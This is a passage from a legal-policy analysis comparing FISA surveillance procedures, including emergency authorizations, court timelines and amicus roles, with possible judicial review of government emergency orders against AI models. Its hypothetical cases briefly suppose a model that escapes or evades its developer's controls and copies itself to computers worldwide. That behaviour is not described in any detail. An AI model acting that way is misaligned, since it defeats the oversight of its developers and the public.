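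An internal tribunal avoids the Article III problem and makes it harder for the president to blame somebody else. But its members work for the president, who may ignore their decisions. Reason doubted that they would be more skeptical than a court. Goldsmith thought the proposal added little to the review that officials already conducted, and asked how an elaborate internal hearing could keep up with decisions that supposedly had to be made too quickly for a judge.

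### Can Congress make a judge's approval compulsory?

Prior approval is a strong check only if officials have no lawful way around it. FISA's exclusivity clause is meant to ensure this by making FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the only means of conducting electronic surveillance inside the country, unless Congress expressly provides another. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 1809*, an official who intentionally goes outside these laws can face up to 10 years in prison. Even after Congress declares war, the president can authorize surveillance without a court order for only 15 days.

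Presidents have not always accepted that Congress can bind them this way. In the 2002 appeal, the Department of Justice claimed that the president had inherent authority to conduct warrantless surveillance of foreign threats. The Court of Review took that authority for granted and wrote that, if the president has it, "FISA could not encroach on the President's constitutional power." Read broadly, the remark would make the exclusivity clause unenforceable whenever a president relied on this power.

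The remark is weaker than it sounds because the government had applied to the surveillance court and wanted its order without the extra conditions, so nobody needed a ruling on what the president could do without the court. The Court of Review relied on earlier decisions about the president's own power, and the main one involved surveillance from before FISA. Congress enacted the exclusivity clause in its present form in 2008, but such a clause doesn't guarantee that the executive will obey it. Congress had already made FISA the only route in 1978, yet Donohue recounts that the Bush administration ran a surveillance program entirely outside it after the September 11 attacks.

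Lawyers usually analyze this dispute using a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents have the least power when they act against the will of Congress. They can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does so for foreign intelligence surveillance.

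Whether Congress can require a judge's approval for secret AI emergency action probably depends on where the government acts. An order to an American company resembles Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he also defended as necessary in an emergency, so Congress could very likely require approval first. The Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant for most searches of a company's private premises. A president would have the strongest claim to act without a judge in an operation abroad to stop an attack.

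### Probable cause and imminent catastrophic risk

The tests in these laws and proposals ask for different kinds of judgment.

| | Criminal wiretap | FISA wiretap | Drone strike on an American, under Holder's conditions | AI suspension under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | Probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using the phone or is about to | The target is a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans and an imminent threat; capture is infeasible; the strike follows the laws of war | A present or impending risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
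| Main subject | A person's conduct | A person's links to a foreign power | A person's role, a prediction and a military judgment | What a technical system may do or help people do |
| Earlier rulings to guide a judge | Very many | Many, mostly secret | Some on who belongs to al-Qaeda | Almost none |

The U.S. Code allows a surveillance court judge to consider facts about the target's future activities, as well as past ones, when deciding whether there is probable cause. Judges also predict behavior when they decide, for example, whether a defendant is too dangerous to release before trial. But these are predictions about people, and judges can compare them with many earlier cases.

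An imminent catastrophic risk usually depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose experts tell a judge that there is a 50% chance that criminals will get access to a model. If they do, there is a 20% chance that they will use it to break into a hospital network, and if they break in, a 10% chance that the attack will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Multiplying the three gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. In a real case, experts might disagree about each number by a factor of ten.

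Even if everyone accepted the 1% estimate, the judge would still have to decide whether it was enough. The FRONTIER Act requires a "material" risk but gives no percentage. Probable cause has no official percentage either, but judges have long experience of what satisfies it. A 1% chance of 50 deaths might justify suspending a model for two days but not for 90 if clinics depend on it. Choosing between those options means weighing one harm against another, which is normally the job of elected officials and the agencies they supervise.

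Congress could make the judge's task easier by narrowing the list of dangers. The draft that Anthropic circulated did some of this by covering only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the government would still have had to show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent.

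The other way is to ask the judge only whether an official's prediction has reasonable support. The surveillance court already reviews an official's certification about an American target in a similar way. A judge can answer that question without becoming an AI expert. But a mistaken official will win approval more often, especially if the judge has seen only the official's evidence.

### The question for the judge in each case

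In Case A, the order to suspend a model, a judge could ask whether there is a present or impending risk that the model will help criminals carry out a hospital attack causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

This is partly a judicial question. The company and the government are real opponents, so Article III poses little difficulty, and the company can challenge the order even if the first hearing is one-sided. The difficulty is that the order rests on a prediction. Congress could ask the judge to rule on the facts behind it, such as whether the model broke into comparable networks in tests and whether the suspected criminals can use it. The judge could also rule on whether a narrower order, such as closing certain accounts, would remove the danger. The commerce secretary would still decide whether stopping the attack was worth the disruption, and the judge would check that the secretary's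 reasons made sense.

In Case B, the secret search, the judge would decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the computers contain evidence that someone is illegally hiding the model's escape.

Judges answer questions of this form every day, but finding a law that fits is a problem. FISA permits secret physical searches only if the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Court of Review noted that this requirement keeps FISA from covering purely domestic terrorism. It would also exclude an employee who hides a model's escape to protect the company. An ordinary warrant requires a link to a crime. If hiding an escaped model broke no criminal law, Congress would have to make it a crime or create a new kind of warrant.

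**Case C: the cyber operation abroad.** Officials would most want to know whether disabling the foreign system is necessary and whether it is worth the risk of retaliation.

That question calls for military and diplomatic judgment, not a judicial ruling, and the answer may change within hours if the operators move the system to another data center. Congress could instead have a judge decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the system is preparing attacks on American power companies, much as judges decided who belonged to al-Qaeda. But no later court case is likely, and the president would have a strong claim to act in the country's defense without permission. A finding of probable cause would also lend a judge's authority to the whole operation, even though the judge had examined only one of the facts behind it. Because of *Jaber*, the data center's owners could not count on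 an American court to review the operation afterward. The members of Congress who receive notice may be the only people outside the executive branch who ever examine it.

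## How quickly a judge can act

A judge who can answer the legal question may still answer it too late. The surveillance court normally takes about a week to handle an application. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance before a judge decides whether it may continue. This later decision, called ratification, is the main alternative to prior approval when time is short.

### The ordinary week

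The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application, a near-final draft that still lacks the senior officials' signatures, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court set the seven-day period itself. In FISA, Congress required only that the judges work "as expeditiously as possible".

One of the 11 judges is on duty in Washington each week, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Suppose the FBI sends in its draft application to wiretap the Chicago engineer. The court's staff won't tell the government who the next week's judge is until close of business on Friday, after the deadline for that week's drafts has passed, so officials can't hold a request back for a judge they expect to be sympathetic. Meanwhile, one of the court's lawyers checks the draft, calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses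 for the judge.

The judge reads both documents and may be ready to approve the application, or may want more facts or a hearing. The government then files the signed final version. Under the court's rules at the time, it could do so as late as two hours before a hearing (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2006).

The week is typical only for familiar requests. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that novel or complex applications sometimes take longer and usually need extra written argument. For the yearly rules under Section 702, the government typically sent the court a draft about a month before the final version. The first request to suspend an AI model would be novel, so it might also take more than a week.

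A judge can also act in under seven days. The seven-day period does not apply to emergencies, and Walton noted that the court can waive it in other cases.

### Starting without the judge

The U.S. Code sets out how an emergency wiretap works:

1. The attorney general decides that officials need the surveillance before they could obtain an order, even if they worked diligently.
2. The attorney general also decides that the facts would justify an ordinary order, so officials still need probable cause.
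3. The attorney general, or someone acting on the attorney general's behalf, tells a judge of the court at the time. The judge's agreement is not necessary.
4. The government applies to the court as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
5. The surveillance stops when officials have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or when seven days have passed without an order, whichever happens first.

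FISA gives the judge no deadline for ruling on an emergency application, but a slow judge can't prolong the surveillance, which must stop after seven days without a court order. If the government waits until the sixth day to apply, it has only one day left to get an order, so officials have good reason to apply early.

If the judge refuses, or the surveillance ends without an order, the government may not use what it learned as evidence or disclose it in any proceeding before a court, agency or legislative committee. It also may not use or share information about an American in any other way unless that person consents. The attorney general can waive this second ban if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. An AI emergency would often involve such a threat, so officials might be able to keep using much of what they had learned even after a judge refused.

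A refusal may also end the secrecy, because the judge must normally ensure that any American named in the application is told that the government applied, when the surveillance took place, and whether it obtained any information. The U.S. Code allows the judge to postpone or drop this notice.

FISA also lets the head of an agency continue surveillance for up to 72 hours when a foreigner the agency is lawfully watching abroad turns up in the United States and a gap would endanger someone's life or safety. The agency head must promptly tell the attorney general and request an emergency authorization as soon as practicable. If neither the attorney general nor the court approves, the agency may not keep what it collected in those 72 hours, again with an exception for threats to life.

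### From 24 hours to seven days

In 1978 Congress gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply to the court after starting emergency surveillance. In December 2001 it extended the limit to 72 hours. Emergencies had become much more common since the September 11 attacks, and Justice Department lawyers had trouble gathering the facts and signatures for a full application in a day. Congress extended the limit to seven days in July 2008, after the Bush administration argued for more than a year that FISA's paperwork was taking up too much of its intelligence staff's time.

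Neither extension allowed surveillance to start sooner, because the attorney general could already start it immediately. The extra time made the paperwork easier, but it also let the government keep someone under surveillance for a week, instead of a day, before a judge examined the evidence.

Public figures on emergencies are sparse. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that the government had used the emergency procedure more than 170 times after the September 11 attacks, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. In its annual public report, the Justice Department (2026) counted 254 final applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025 but did not say how many followed an emergency authorization or how many of those a judge refused. The congressional intelligence and judiciary committees receive more detailed figures. Without those figures, outsiders can't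 tell whether attorneys general use the power carefully or whether judges rarely say no once surveillance has begun.

### Approvals by phone on September 11

Royce Lamberth, the court's presiding judge in 2001, was in his car near the Pentagon when the hijacked plane hit it. In 2007 he told an audience of librarians that he had called for help getting through the traffic and had approved five surveillance requests by cell phone before officers reached him. He also described approving requests at home at three in the morning.

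Lamberth's story is the best evidence that a judge can give prior approval within minutes. Such an approval would have fitted easily into the 90 minutes the government gave Anthropic in June 2026. But a judge on a cell phone can't read a file and must rely on an official's summary. Lamberth had also dealt with such requests for years, and he knew an attack was under way. A judge who had to decide by phone whether an AI model was about to cause a disaster would have much less to base the decision on.

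### The captured soldiers in 2007

Insurgents ambushed an American unit south of Baghdad on May 12, 2007, and three soldiers went missing. Three days later, the government took more than nine hours to begin emergency surveillance of some of the suspected kidnappers' communications. The kidnappers were foreigners in Iraq, but their messages traveled over a cable through the United States, so FISA applied.

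The Bush administration used the case to argue that FISA was dangerously slow. In September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave Congress a timeline. *Bush Administration Bungling Slows Search for Soldiers*, by the staff of the Democratic-led House Intelligence Committee, reproduced it with hostile comments. The Associated Press' *OK to spy on kidnappers took 9 hours* (2007) reported the same times.

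The court had acted quickly the day before. On May 14 the government asked it to amend an existing order that had some bearing on the kidnapping, and the court did so the same day. On May 15 officials wanted more:

| Time on May 15 | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:52 a.m. | Agencies discuss ways to collect more intelligence; the National Security Agency (NSA) tells the Justice Department that it will need FISA authority for some of it | 52 minutes |
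| 10:52 a.m. to 12:53 p.m. | The NSA's top lawyer concludes that the case meets the requirements for an emergency authorization | 2 hours 1 minute |
| 12:53 to 5:15 p.m. | Administration lawyers and intelligence officials discuss legal and operational issues | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| 5:15 to 7:18 p.m. | The Justice Department's FISA office receives the formal request and looks for someone who can sign it; Attorney General Alberto Gonzales approves it | 2 hours 3 minutes |
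| 7:18 to 7:38 p.m. | The FBI passes on the approval and the surveillance starts | 20 minutes |

The whole process took 9 hours and 38 minutes, and officials spent none of that time waiting for a judge. The law required them only to tell a judge after Gonzales had decided.

Finding Gonzales took so long because he was at a conference in Texas. At 5:30 p.m. the duty lawyer tried to reach the solicitor general, who was acting attorney general while Gonzales was away, but he had gone home. According to the committee's staff, the deputy attorney general had resigned the day before. Congress had also allowed the head of the department's national security division to sign, but the department didn't change its internal rules to let him do so until June 12.

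#### Whose delay was it?

Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, mainly blamed the legal standard, which required officials to establish probable cause even for foreigners in a foreign country. At a hearing on September 20, published as the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Hearing* (2008), he recalled a delay of about 12 hours, somewhat longer than his office's timeline later showed. He conceded that officials could have moved faster "on the edges", but pointed out that the NSA could have listened at once if the kidnappers had used a radio or a local cell phone.

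Speaking generally, Kenneth Wainstein, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, told the committee that approval was almost instantaneous once officials had made the required showing, wherever the attorney general was. In this case, approval took about two hours. Wainstein also said that an official who skipped the showing could face criminal penalties.

The committee's chairman, Silvestre Reyes, thought an emergency authorization took only "a phone call". He relied partly on James Baker, the former head of the Justice Department's FISA office, who had testified that approval could take minutes and that the attorney general could give it orally. Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Justice Department Official Contradicts Intel Chief* reported that Baker also thought the process had "worked during wartime". Baker knew the system well, but he had not handled the kidnapping because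 he had left that job in January 2007, according to his *Testimony of James A. Baker* (2007).

The main disagreement is over the four hours and 22 minutes of discussion that afternoon. The Democratic staff called it legal wrangling and put it at more than five hours, which their own timeline contradicts. A Justice Department spokesman told the Associated Press that the NSA lawyer's opinion was not enough. The department wanted more information and had to settle new legal questions before taking the request to the attorney general. Reuters' *US details wiretap delays in Iraq kidnap case* (2007) quoted an intelligence official's letter saying the government had to spend "valuable time" obtaining the authorization.

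Both sides were partly right. The two hours spent finding someone to sign were an administrative failure that the department could have prevented by naming a reachable deputy. FISA probably did cause some of the afternoon's delay, because officials who must later prove their case to a judge will check it first. But the public timeline doesn't separate legal questions from operational ones, which might have come up under any law. It also doesn't show whether earlier surveillance would have helped. Searchers found one soldier dead later that month and recovered the remains of the other two in 2008.

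Extending the deadline to seven days would have saved no time that day, because all the delay came before Gonzales signed. In October 2007 the Democratic majority proposed the House Intelligence Committee's *Responsible Electronic Surveillance That Is Overseen, Reviewed, and Effective Act of 2007* (2007), which would instead have required judges to rule on emergency applications within 24 hours of receiving them and increased the court from 11 judges to 15. Congress included neither change in the law it passed in 2008.

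### Britain's three working days

In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept communications before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant before the commissioner approves it, and the commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue.

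A warrant that a minister issues on a Monday therefore needs a commissioner's decision by Thursday. If the minister issues it on a Friday, the commissioner has until Wednesday, and a public holiday adds another day. Even then the British deadline is usually shorter than the American one.

If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner may order the agency to destroy what it collected, or may set conditions on keeping it. Anything the agency did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful.

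British law applies a similar procedure to equipment interference, its term for government hacking. Here the commissioner can authorize further interference after a refusal so that an agency can shut down what it started. For example, agents who have installed spying software on a computer may need to enter it again to turn the software off.

The British commissioner also has a broader task than an American surveillance judge. The commissioner reviews whether the minister could properly conclude that the warrant was necessary and proportionate, which involves weighing the intrusion against its purpose. An AI emergency order would raise the same kind of question, because suspending a model may harm the people who rely on it. Three working days would give a judge some time to hear from the company and a few of its customers, but probably not enough to test the model thoroughly.

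### Setting a deadline for AI emergencies

If Congress adopted ratification for AI, it would have to decide who may act before a judge rules. The captured soldiers' case shows the risk of relying on one or two senior people. But letting many officials start an emergency order would make mistakes more likely and responsibility harder to trace. Congress could name one cabinet secretary and a short list of deputies, and require that one of them be reachable at all times. The court would need a similar arrangement for its judges.

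The deadline should depend on how much harm a mistaken action does before a judge reviews it. Someone wrongly put under surveillance for a week suffers a serious invasion of privacy, but can usually go on living and working as before. Mistakenly suspending an AI model does visible damage from the first hour, especially if hospitals or banks use it. That is a reason to give a judge less time to review a suspension than FISA allows for a wiretap. A judge could meet the 24-hour limit that the House committee proposed in 2007 by first deciding only whether the evidence justified a few more days of suspension, then holding a fuller hearing within that time.

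Under FISA, the surveillance stops if the judge misses the deadline. Applying that rule to an order suspending a dangerous AI model would be riskier, because a judge's illness or a long hearing could put the model back in use. But letting the order continue until the judge rules would reward officials for submitting a confusing or incomplete file. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring another judge to take over immediately and allowing one short extension.

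Officials who acted on weak evidence should also face a penalty when a judge refuses approval. FISA makes it harder for them to use what they learned. A suspension has no such built-in penalty, because a government that wanted a model offline for three days would already have achieved that by the time a judge refused. The law could instead require the government to compensate the company for its losses, or ban a new order based on the same facts. The July FRONTIER Act includes such a ban for its provisional orders.

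#### Actions that nobody can reverse

Ratification works best when the judge can still mostly undo the action. Even the interception of calls can be only partly undone. An agency can delete the recordings and keep them out of court, but its officers will remember what they heard.

Suspending a model is largely reversible, but copying one in secret is harder to undo. The government can delete its copy, but if hackers have already stolen it, the company has permanently lost control of its most valuable secret. Destroying every copy of a model is worse still, because the company would have to pay to train it again, and the new version might behave differently.

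Congress could therefore let officials take only reversible steps before a judge rules. For example, they could order a company to disconnect a model and keep a sealed copy, but would need prior approval to order the model deleted. The sealed copy would also preserve the evidence the company would need to show that officials had been wrong about the model.

A model that copies itself to computers around the world, or helps someone release a biological weapon, could do permanent harm while a judge is still reviewing the request. This is a strong argument for letting officials disconnect a model immediately, but a weaker one for letting them destroy it, since they can usually wait a few days for a judge once the model is safely offline.

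A secret cyber operation abroad is harder to divide into a reversible step and a permanent one. Once the United States has disabled the foreign data center, it may have revealed how it got in, and it can't undo the other country's retaliation. A judge who reviewed the operation three days later could tell officials to stop anything still running and could criticize the decision. But if the operation had lasted only ten minutes, the judge would be too late to approve or stop it.

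## Who argues against the government

When the FBI asks a judge to approve a wiretap on the Chicago engineer, nobody speaks for the engineer. A spy who knew about the request would stop using the phone, so the hearing has to be ex parte. The judge must look for weaknesses in the government's case without help from an opposing lawyer.

Some members of Congress objected in 1978 that no one would argue against the government. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh 2022) quotes Representative George Danielson, who asked who would be the "counter-advocate" when the executive branch applied for a warrant. Senator William Hathaway suggested designating someone to protect the target's rights. Most members accepted the procedure because police also apply for ordinary search warrants without the suspect present.

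### What the judge doesn't hear

Suppose the government alleges in its application that the engineer copied files before each of four meetings with a foreign intelligence officer. The engineer might have a good explanation, such as that the employer arranged the meetings and the files were slides for a public talk. The judge will learn this only if the FBI knows and discloses it. Lawyers in an ex parte hearing must tell the judge every important fact they know, including facts that hurt their case. Officials have sometimes failed to do so, and the duty doesn't cover facts that nobody in the government looked for.

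The court's own lawyers partly make up for this. They already analyzed draft applications before Congress required it in 2024 for wiretap requests against Americans. Under the current law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1803*, a lawyer must give the judge a written opinion on whether the evidence supports probable cause and describe any serious flaws. The lawyer also recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the application, ask for more information, or impose conditions.

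A lawyer who reads these applications regularly can notice a missing step in the argument. But the lawyer works from the government's file and can't call the engineer's employer to ask about the meetings. The lawyer's job is also to advise the judge rather than to win the case for the engineer.

Unlike people searched under an ordinary warrant, FISA targets rarely get to challenge the order later, because the government has to notify them only if it intends to use the results against them in a legal proceeding. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists two criminal proceedings with such a notice in 2024 and six in 2025. The Justice Department reported that between 500 and 999 people were targeted for electronic surveillance in 2025. These figures don't give an exact rate, because some prosecutions use surveillance from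 earlier years and many foreign targets will never face an American court, but they suggest that very few targets ever get to contest an order.

Even a defendant who receives notice may never see the application. If the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security, the trial judge reviews the application in private.

### The 2015 reform

The lack of an opponent became a more serious problem after September 11, when the surveillance court began approving whole programs as well as individual wiretaps. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, said that reviewing programs after hearing only the government's side had turned the court into "something like an administrative agency". In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk with the court's approval. Members of Congress then proposed several ways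 to give the judges another point of view.

The boldest proposals would have created an independent office to oppose the government in the surveillance court. Depending on the bill, the office's lawyers could have joined cases on their own initiative, demanded evidence and appealed. The Congressional Research Service doubted that this was constitutional, because under Article III a person normally needs a personal stake in a case to appeal it.

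John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, objected that officials would share less information with judges if an independent opponent could also hear it, and that the judges would then struggle to get complete information in time. He presented this as the judiciary's view in a letter, but the chief judge of a federal appeals court wrote to Congress to object to the letter. Congress dropped the independent office and chose a weaker design in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

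#### When the judge must appoint an amicus

The act requires the court to appoint an amicus when the judge decides that an application presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge issues a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". The judge does not have to explain that finding. In other cases the judge may appoint an amicus, including a technical expert.

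The presiding judges of the surveillance court and the Court of Review choose a pool of at least five people to serve as amici curiae. Members must be eligible for access to classified information and know about privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful subject. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* names four technologists and six lawyers, two of whom joined in February 2026. Patel and Koreh thought the earlier pool leaned heavily toward former prosecutors and national security officials, and that this made the court look reluctant to hear from civil liberties advocates.

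#### What the amicus can see and do

An amicus can read the application, earlier legal rulings and other material that the judge considers relevant. The judge therefore decides how much the amicus sees, but may not know what is missing. The government can withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, and the judge can still meet government lawyers without the amicus.

Unlike the government, the amicus has no right to appeal. If the amicus's argument fails, only the surveillance court can send the legal question to the Court of Review. Two outside groups had faced a similar obstacle in the 2002 appeal over the limits on prosecutors. The Court of Review let them file briefs and then ruled for the government. They asked the Supreme Court for permission to join the case so that they could appeal, and it refused.

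### How often an amicus takes part

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each appointment separately, so it counts a person twice if they serve in both courts during the same dispute. The table combines the Office's figures with those from Patel and Koreh and from the court's own opinions.

| Period | Amicus participation |
|---|---|
| 1979 to mid-2013 | Two known briefs, both in the 2002 appeal |
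| Mid-2013 to mid-2015 | Seven briefs, six of them in cases about public access to court decisions |
| Mid-2015 to about 2020 | 17 appointments in 13 cases, including two appointments in 2019 |
| 2024 | Seven appointments, shared among five people |
| January 2025 | At least two appointments |

Two disputes that went through both courts account for eight of the 17 appointments, so the early years were less busy than the total makes them look. In 2024 the surveillance court received 352 applications, not counting those under Section 702. Even if each of that year's seven appointments had concerned a different application, an amicus would have taken part in only about 2% of the 352.

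A low rate of amicus appointments is not necessarily a fault, because most applications concern whether familiar law applies to a particular person, and Congress wanted an amicus mainly for new legal questions. But Patel and Koreh found three public decisions in which the court seems to have avoided appointing one.

In June 2015, two weeks after the reform became law, Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide whether the NSA could keep collecting phone records after its legal authority had briefly lapsed. He accepted that the question was novel or significant but declined to appoint an amicus because he saw only one reasonable answer. Patel and Koreh object that he confused "not appropriate" with "not necessary". Their objection is persuasive because Congress had already decided which cases needed a second opinion, and hearing the other side may matter most when a judge already feels certain after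 hearing only one.

That December, Judge Thomas Hogan interpreted new limits on phone records without considering whether to appoint an amicus on two disputed points. In 2017, Judge Rosemary Collyer approved the yearly rules under Section 702 without appointing an amicus or issuing the finding the law required. She had extended her review by several months after learning that the NSA had broken earlier rules, so there had been time for a briefing.

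John Cline, a criminal defense lawyer in the pool, resigned over the lack of work in December 2017, after more than two years without a case. The court seems more willing to use the pool now. In 2024 its judges never found that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

### Did the amicus change the outcome?

Patel and Koreh concluded that judges had mostly rejected the amici's legal arguments and had usually forced changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that agencies were breaking the rules. The amici fared slightly better in three later decisions.

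The earliest case began in December 2018, when the FBI sent the court a draft application to watch several foreigners. FISA requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using each "facility" under surveillance, such as a phone line. The court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist. They argued for a narrow definition of "facility", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons*. In March 2020, Judge Collyer chose a broader definition and approved all the surveillance the FBI wanted. But because of their arguments, she had to explain in writing why the narrow definition was wrong, and the government later published a redacted version of her opinion.

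In January 2025, the same part of FISA led the court to refuse an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique. The court had appointed an amicus because the request raised new legal questions. The judge found no probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each facility or place, as ODNI (2025) announced that July. The judge might have refused without an amicus, but the case shows that the appointment can be more than a formality before an approval.

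The third decision concerned new Section 702 rules for collecting intelligence on the international drug trade. The court appointed two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, as amici in December 2024. Two months later it found that the NSA and CIA's rules for searching, keeping and sharing the results violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Under FISA, information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to protect the country or conduct its foreign affairs, and the agencies' rules had not properly included that stricter test. According to ODNI (2025), the agencies changed the rules and the court approved them in April. Here too, it is uncertain how much the amici influenced the result, but the government had to correct its rules before it could use them.

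### Attempts to strengthen the amicus

In May 2020, Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, tried to give the amicus a larger role. Their amendment would have directed judges to appoint one in more kinds of cases, including investigations involving political candidates, religious groups or the news media. The amicus would have seen more of the government's material and could have asked the court to send a question to the Court of Review. The amendment would also have required the government to disclose evidence that weakened its application.

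The 2020 Lee-Leahy amendment, which would have expanded the role of the court's outside advisers (amici curiae), won 77 votes in the Senate but never became law. House leaders withdrew the amended bill after President Trump threatened to veto it. The Justice Department opposed the amendment partly because it feared that giving an amicus more material could endanger intelligence-sharing arrangements with other countries.

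*The Justice Department's Unconvincing Explanation for Its Reversal on FISA*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, replied that the court's own employees already saw the same information without causing similar alarm. This is a strong answer, since an amicus also needs a security clearance. POGO added that amici deal with legal questions about programs and techniques, not the details of particular intelligence. That reply is weaker for an AI emergency, where the case might depend on one intercepted message from a foreign partner.

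#### The 2024 law

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, Lee offered the amendment again. He reminded senators of the 77 votes and argued that misleading the court was easier when nobody opposed the government. This time the Senate voted it down.

The law that passed did extend the amicus's work in one area, the review of rules under Section 702. The surveillance court must now appoint an amicus for every such review, even if the rules raise no new legal question, unless it finds that an appointment is inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. It should choose someone who knows about both civil liberties and intelligence collection if it can. The court may also appoint several people to one case.

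But the same law limits an amicus to the specific issues that the court identifies, so an amicus who notices a different problem has no right to raise it. The law's provision on privacy arguments now refers only to the privacy of "United States persons", which leaves out most foreigners.

The restriction on issues would matter a great deal in an AI case. Suppose the government says that a model broke into a copy of a hospital's network during a test. A judge who knows little about AI might ask the amicus only whether the test results were accurate. An expert might see that the testers had given the model passwords that real criminals would not have. That could be the most important fact in the case, but it would fall outside the judge's question.

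The 2024 law also created a commission of legislators and executive branch officials to recommend further reforms to FISA.

### Does an amicus take too long?

An amicus needs time to read the file and write an argument, and the government then needs time to answer. In 2015 Saylor suggested that expense or delay could make an appointment inappropriate. Congress partly accepted this concern in 2024 by giving judges up to 60 days, instead of the usual 30, to review Section 702 rules with an amicus, and by allowing a longer review in extraordinary circumstances.

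The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows how the court used those 60 days. The government submitted new Section 702 rules on January 17. The court appointed Jeffress and Mayo four days later, and they filed their brief on February 11. The government replied on February 20, and the judge ruled on March 18, the last day allowed. The previous year's rules remained valid until April 4, so the review did not interrupt any surveillance. In 2024 the court also took only four days to appoint amici to review amended rules, according to ODNI (2025).

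The case that Kris and Johnson argued took much longer, with almost 15 months between the FBI's draft application and Collyer's opinion. The amici may not have caused most of that delay, because the judge also had to settle a difficult legal question. Still, both that schedule and the 60-day one would be useless in an emergency.

If officials can suspend a model first and seek a judge's ratification afterward, the time an amicus needs no longer delays the suspension. The amicus could speak by phone at a first hearing within 24 hours and file a written argument a few days later. The law already requires amicus appointments to be consistent with the court's duty to act quickly. But the court could lose several days if it starts looking for an AI expert after the emergency begins, so one would have to be on call.

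### When the company fights the order

The government often can't carry out surveillance without the help of a phone or internet company. Unlike the target, the company knows about the order and can refuse to obey until a court hears its objections.

In August 2007, Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government direct companies to help it watch people abroad without a separate court order for each target. Yahoo refused to comply that year, arguing that the surveillance would violate its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government asked the surveillance court to order it to comply.

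In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. The government proposed a fine of $250,000 for each day the company refused, and Yahoo began handing over communications in May while it appealed. The Court of Review accepted that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its customers, but ruled against the company in August. As Patel and Koreh recount, it held that the government needs no warrant for national security surveillance of foreign powers or their agents if it reasonably believes they are abroad, though the surveillance must still be reasonable.

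Yahoo lost, but it gave the judges a rare chance to hear from an opponent of the government with its own lawyers and a right to appeal. Congress kept a procedure for such challenges in Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026. A company could petition the surveillance court to cancel or change a directive, and a panel of three judges who lived near Washington handled these petitions.

Few companies have a strong reason to use such a procedure. Under FISA, the government pays them for their help and the law protects them from lawsuits when they obey, while a challenge costs money and may annoy a government that is also a customer. The surveillance court and the Court of Review had made six decisions public before Snowden's disclosures, and Yahoo's was the only one in which a company resisted an order. A company's interests may also differ from its customers'. Yahoo's customers could not have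 asked it to fight for them, because they didn't know about the directives.

### Who would argue in an AI emergency

In Case A, the open order to suspend a model, the company is much better placed to argue against the government than an amicus with no connection to the case. Its engineers know how the model works, it has an obvious reason to fight the order, and it can appeal. It could show, for example, that closing 20 accounts would stop the hospital attack without shutting out everyone else.

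The company still needs time to prepare and access to the government's evidence. In June, Anthropic was given a deadline of ninety minutes, which is barely enough to find the right engineers, let alone prepare a case. If the government relies on a classified intercept, the company's lawyers may lack the clearance to read it, and officials might leave it out of the file that the July FRONTIER Act would let the company see. An amicus with a clearance could examine such evidence for the judge.

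An amicus would also be useful because the company has its own interests. It might play down a real danger to protect its sales, or accept an unjustified order to stay on good terms with the government. In either case, there might be nobody to speak for the clinics that use the model or the hospitals that criminals could attack.

In Case B, the secret search, the people at the company can't know about the request, so nobody would argue against it unless the judge appointed someone. Under the rules for FISA applications, a judge would probably have to consider appointing an amicus for the first search of this kind, because the legal question would be new. By the tenth search the law might be settled, and the judge would then have no duty to appoint anyone. But the facts would be different each time, and the main dispute might be whether a gap in the computer logs shows that an employee is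 hiding the model's escape or only that a disk was full.

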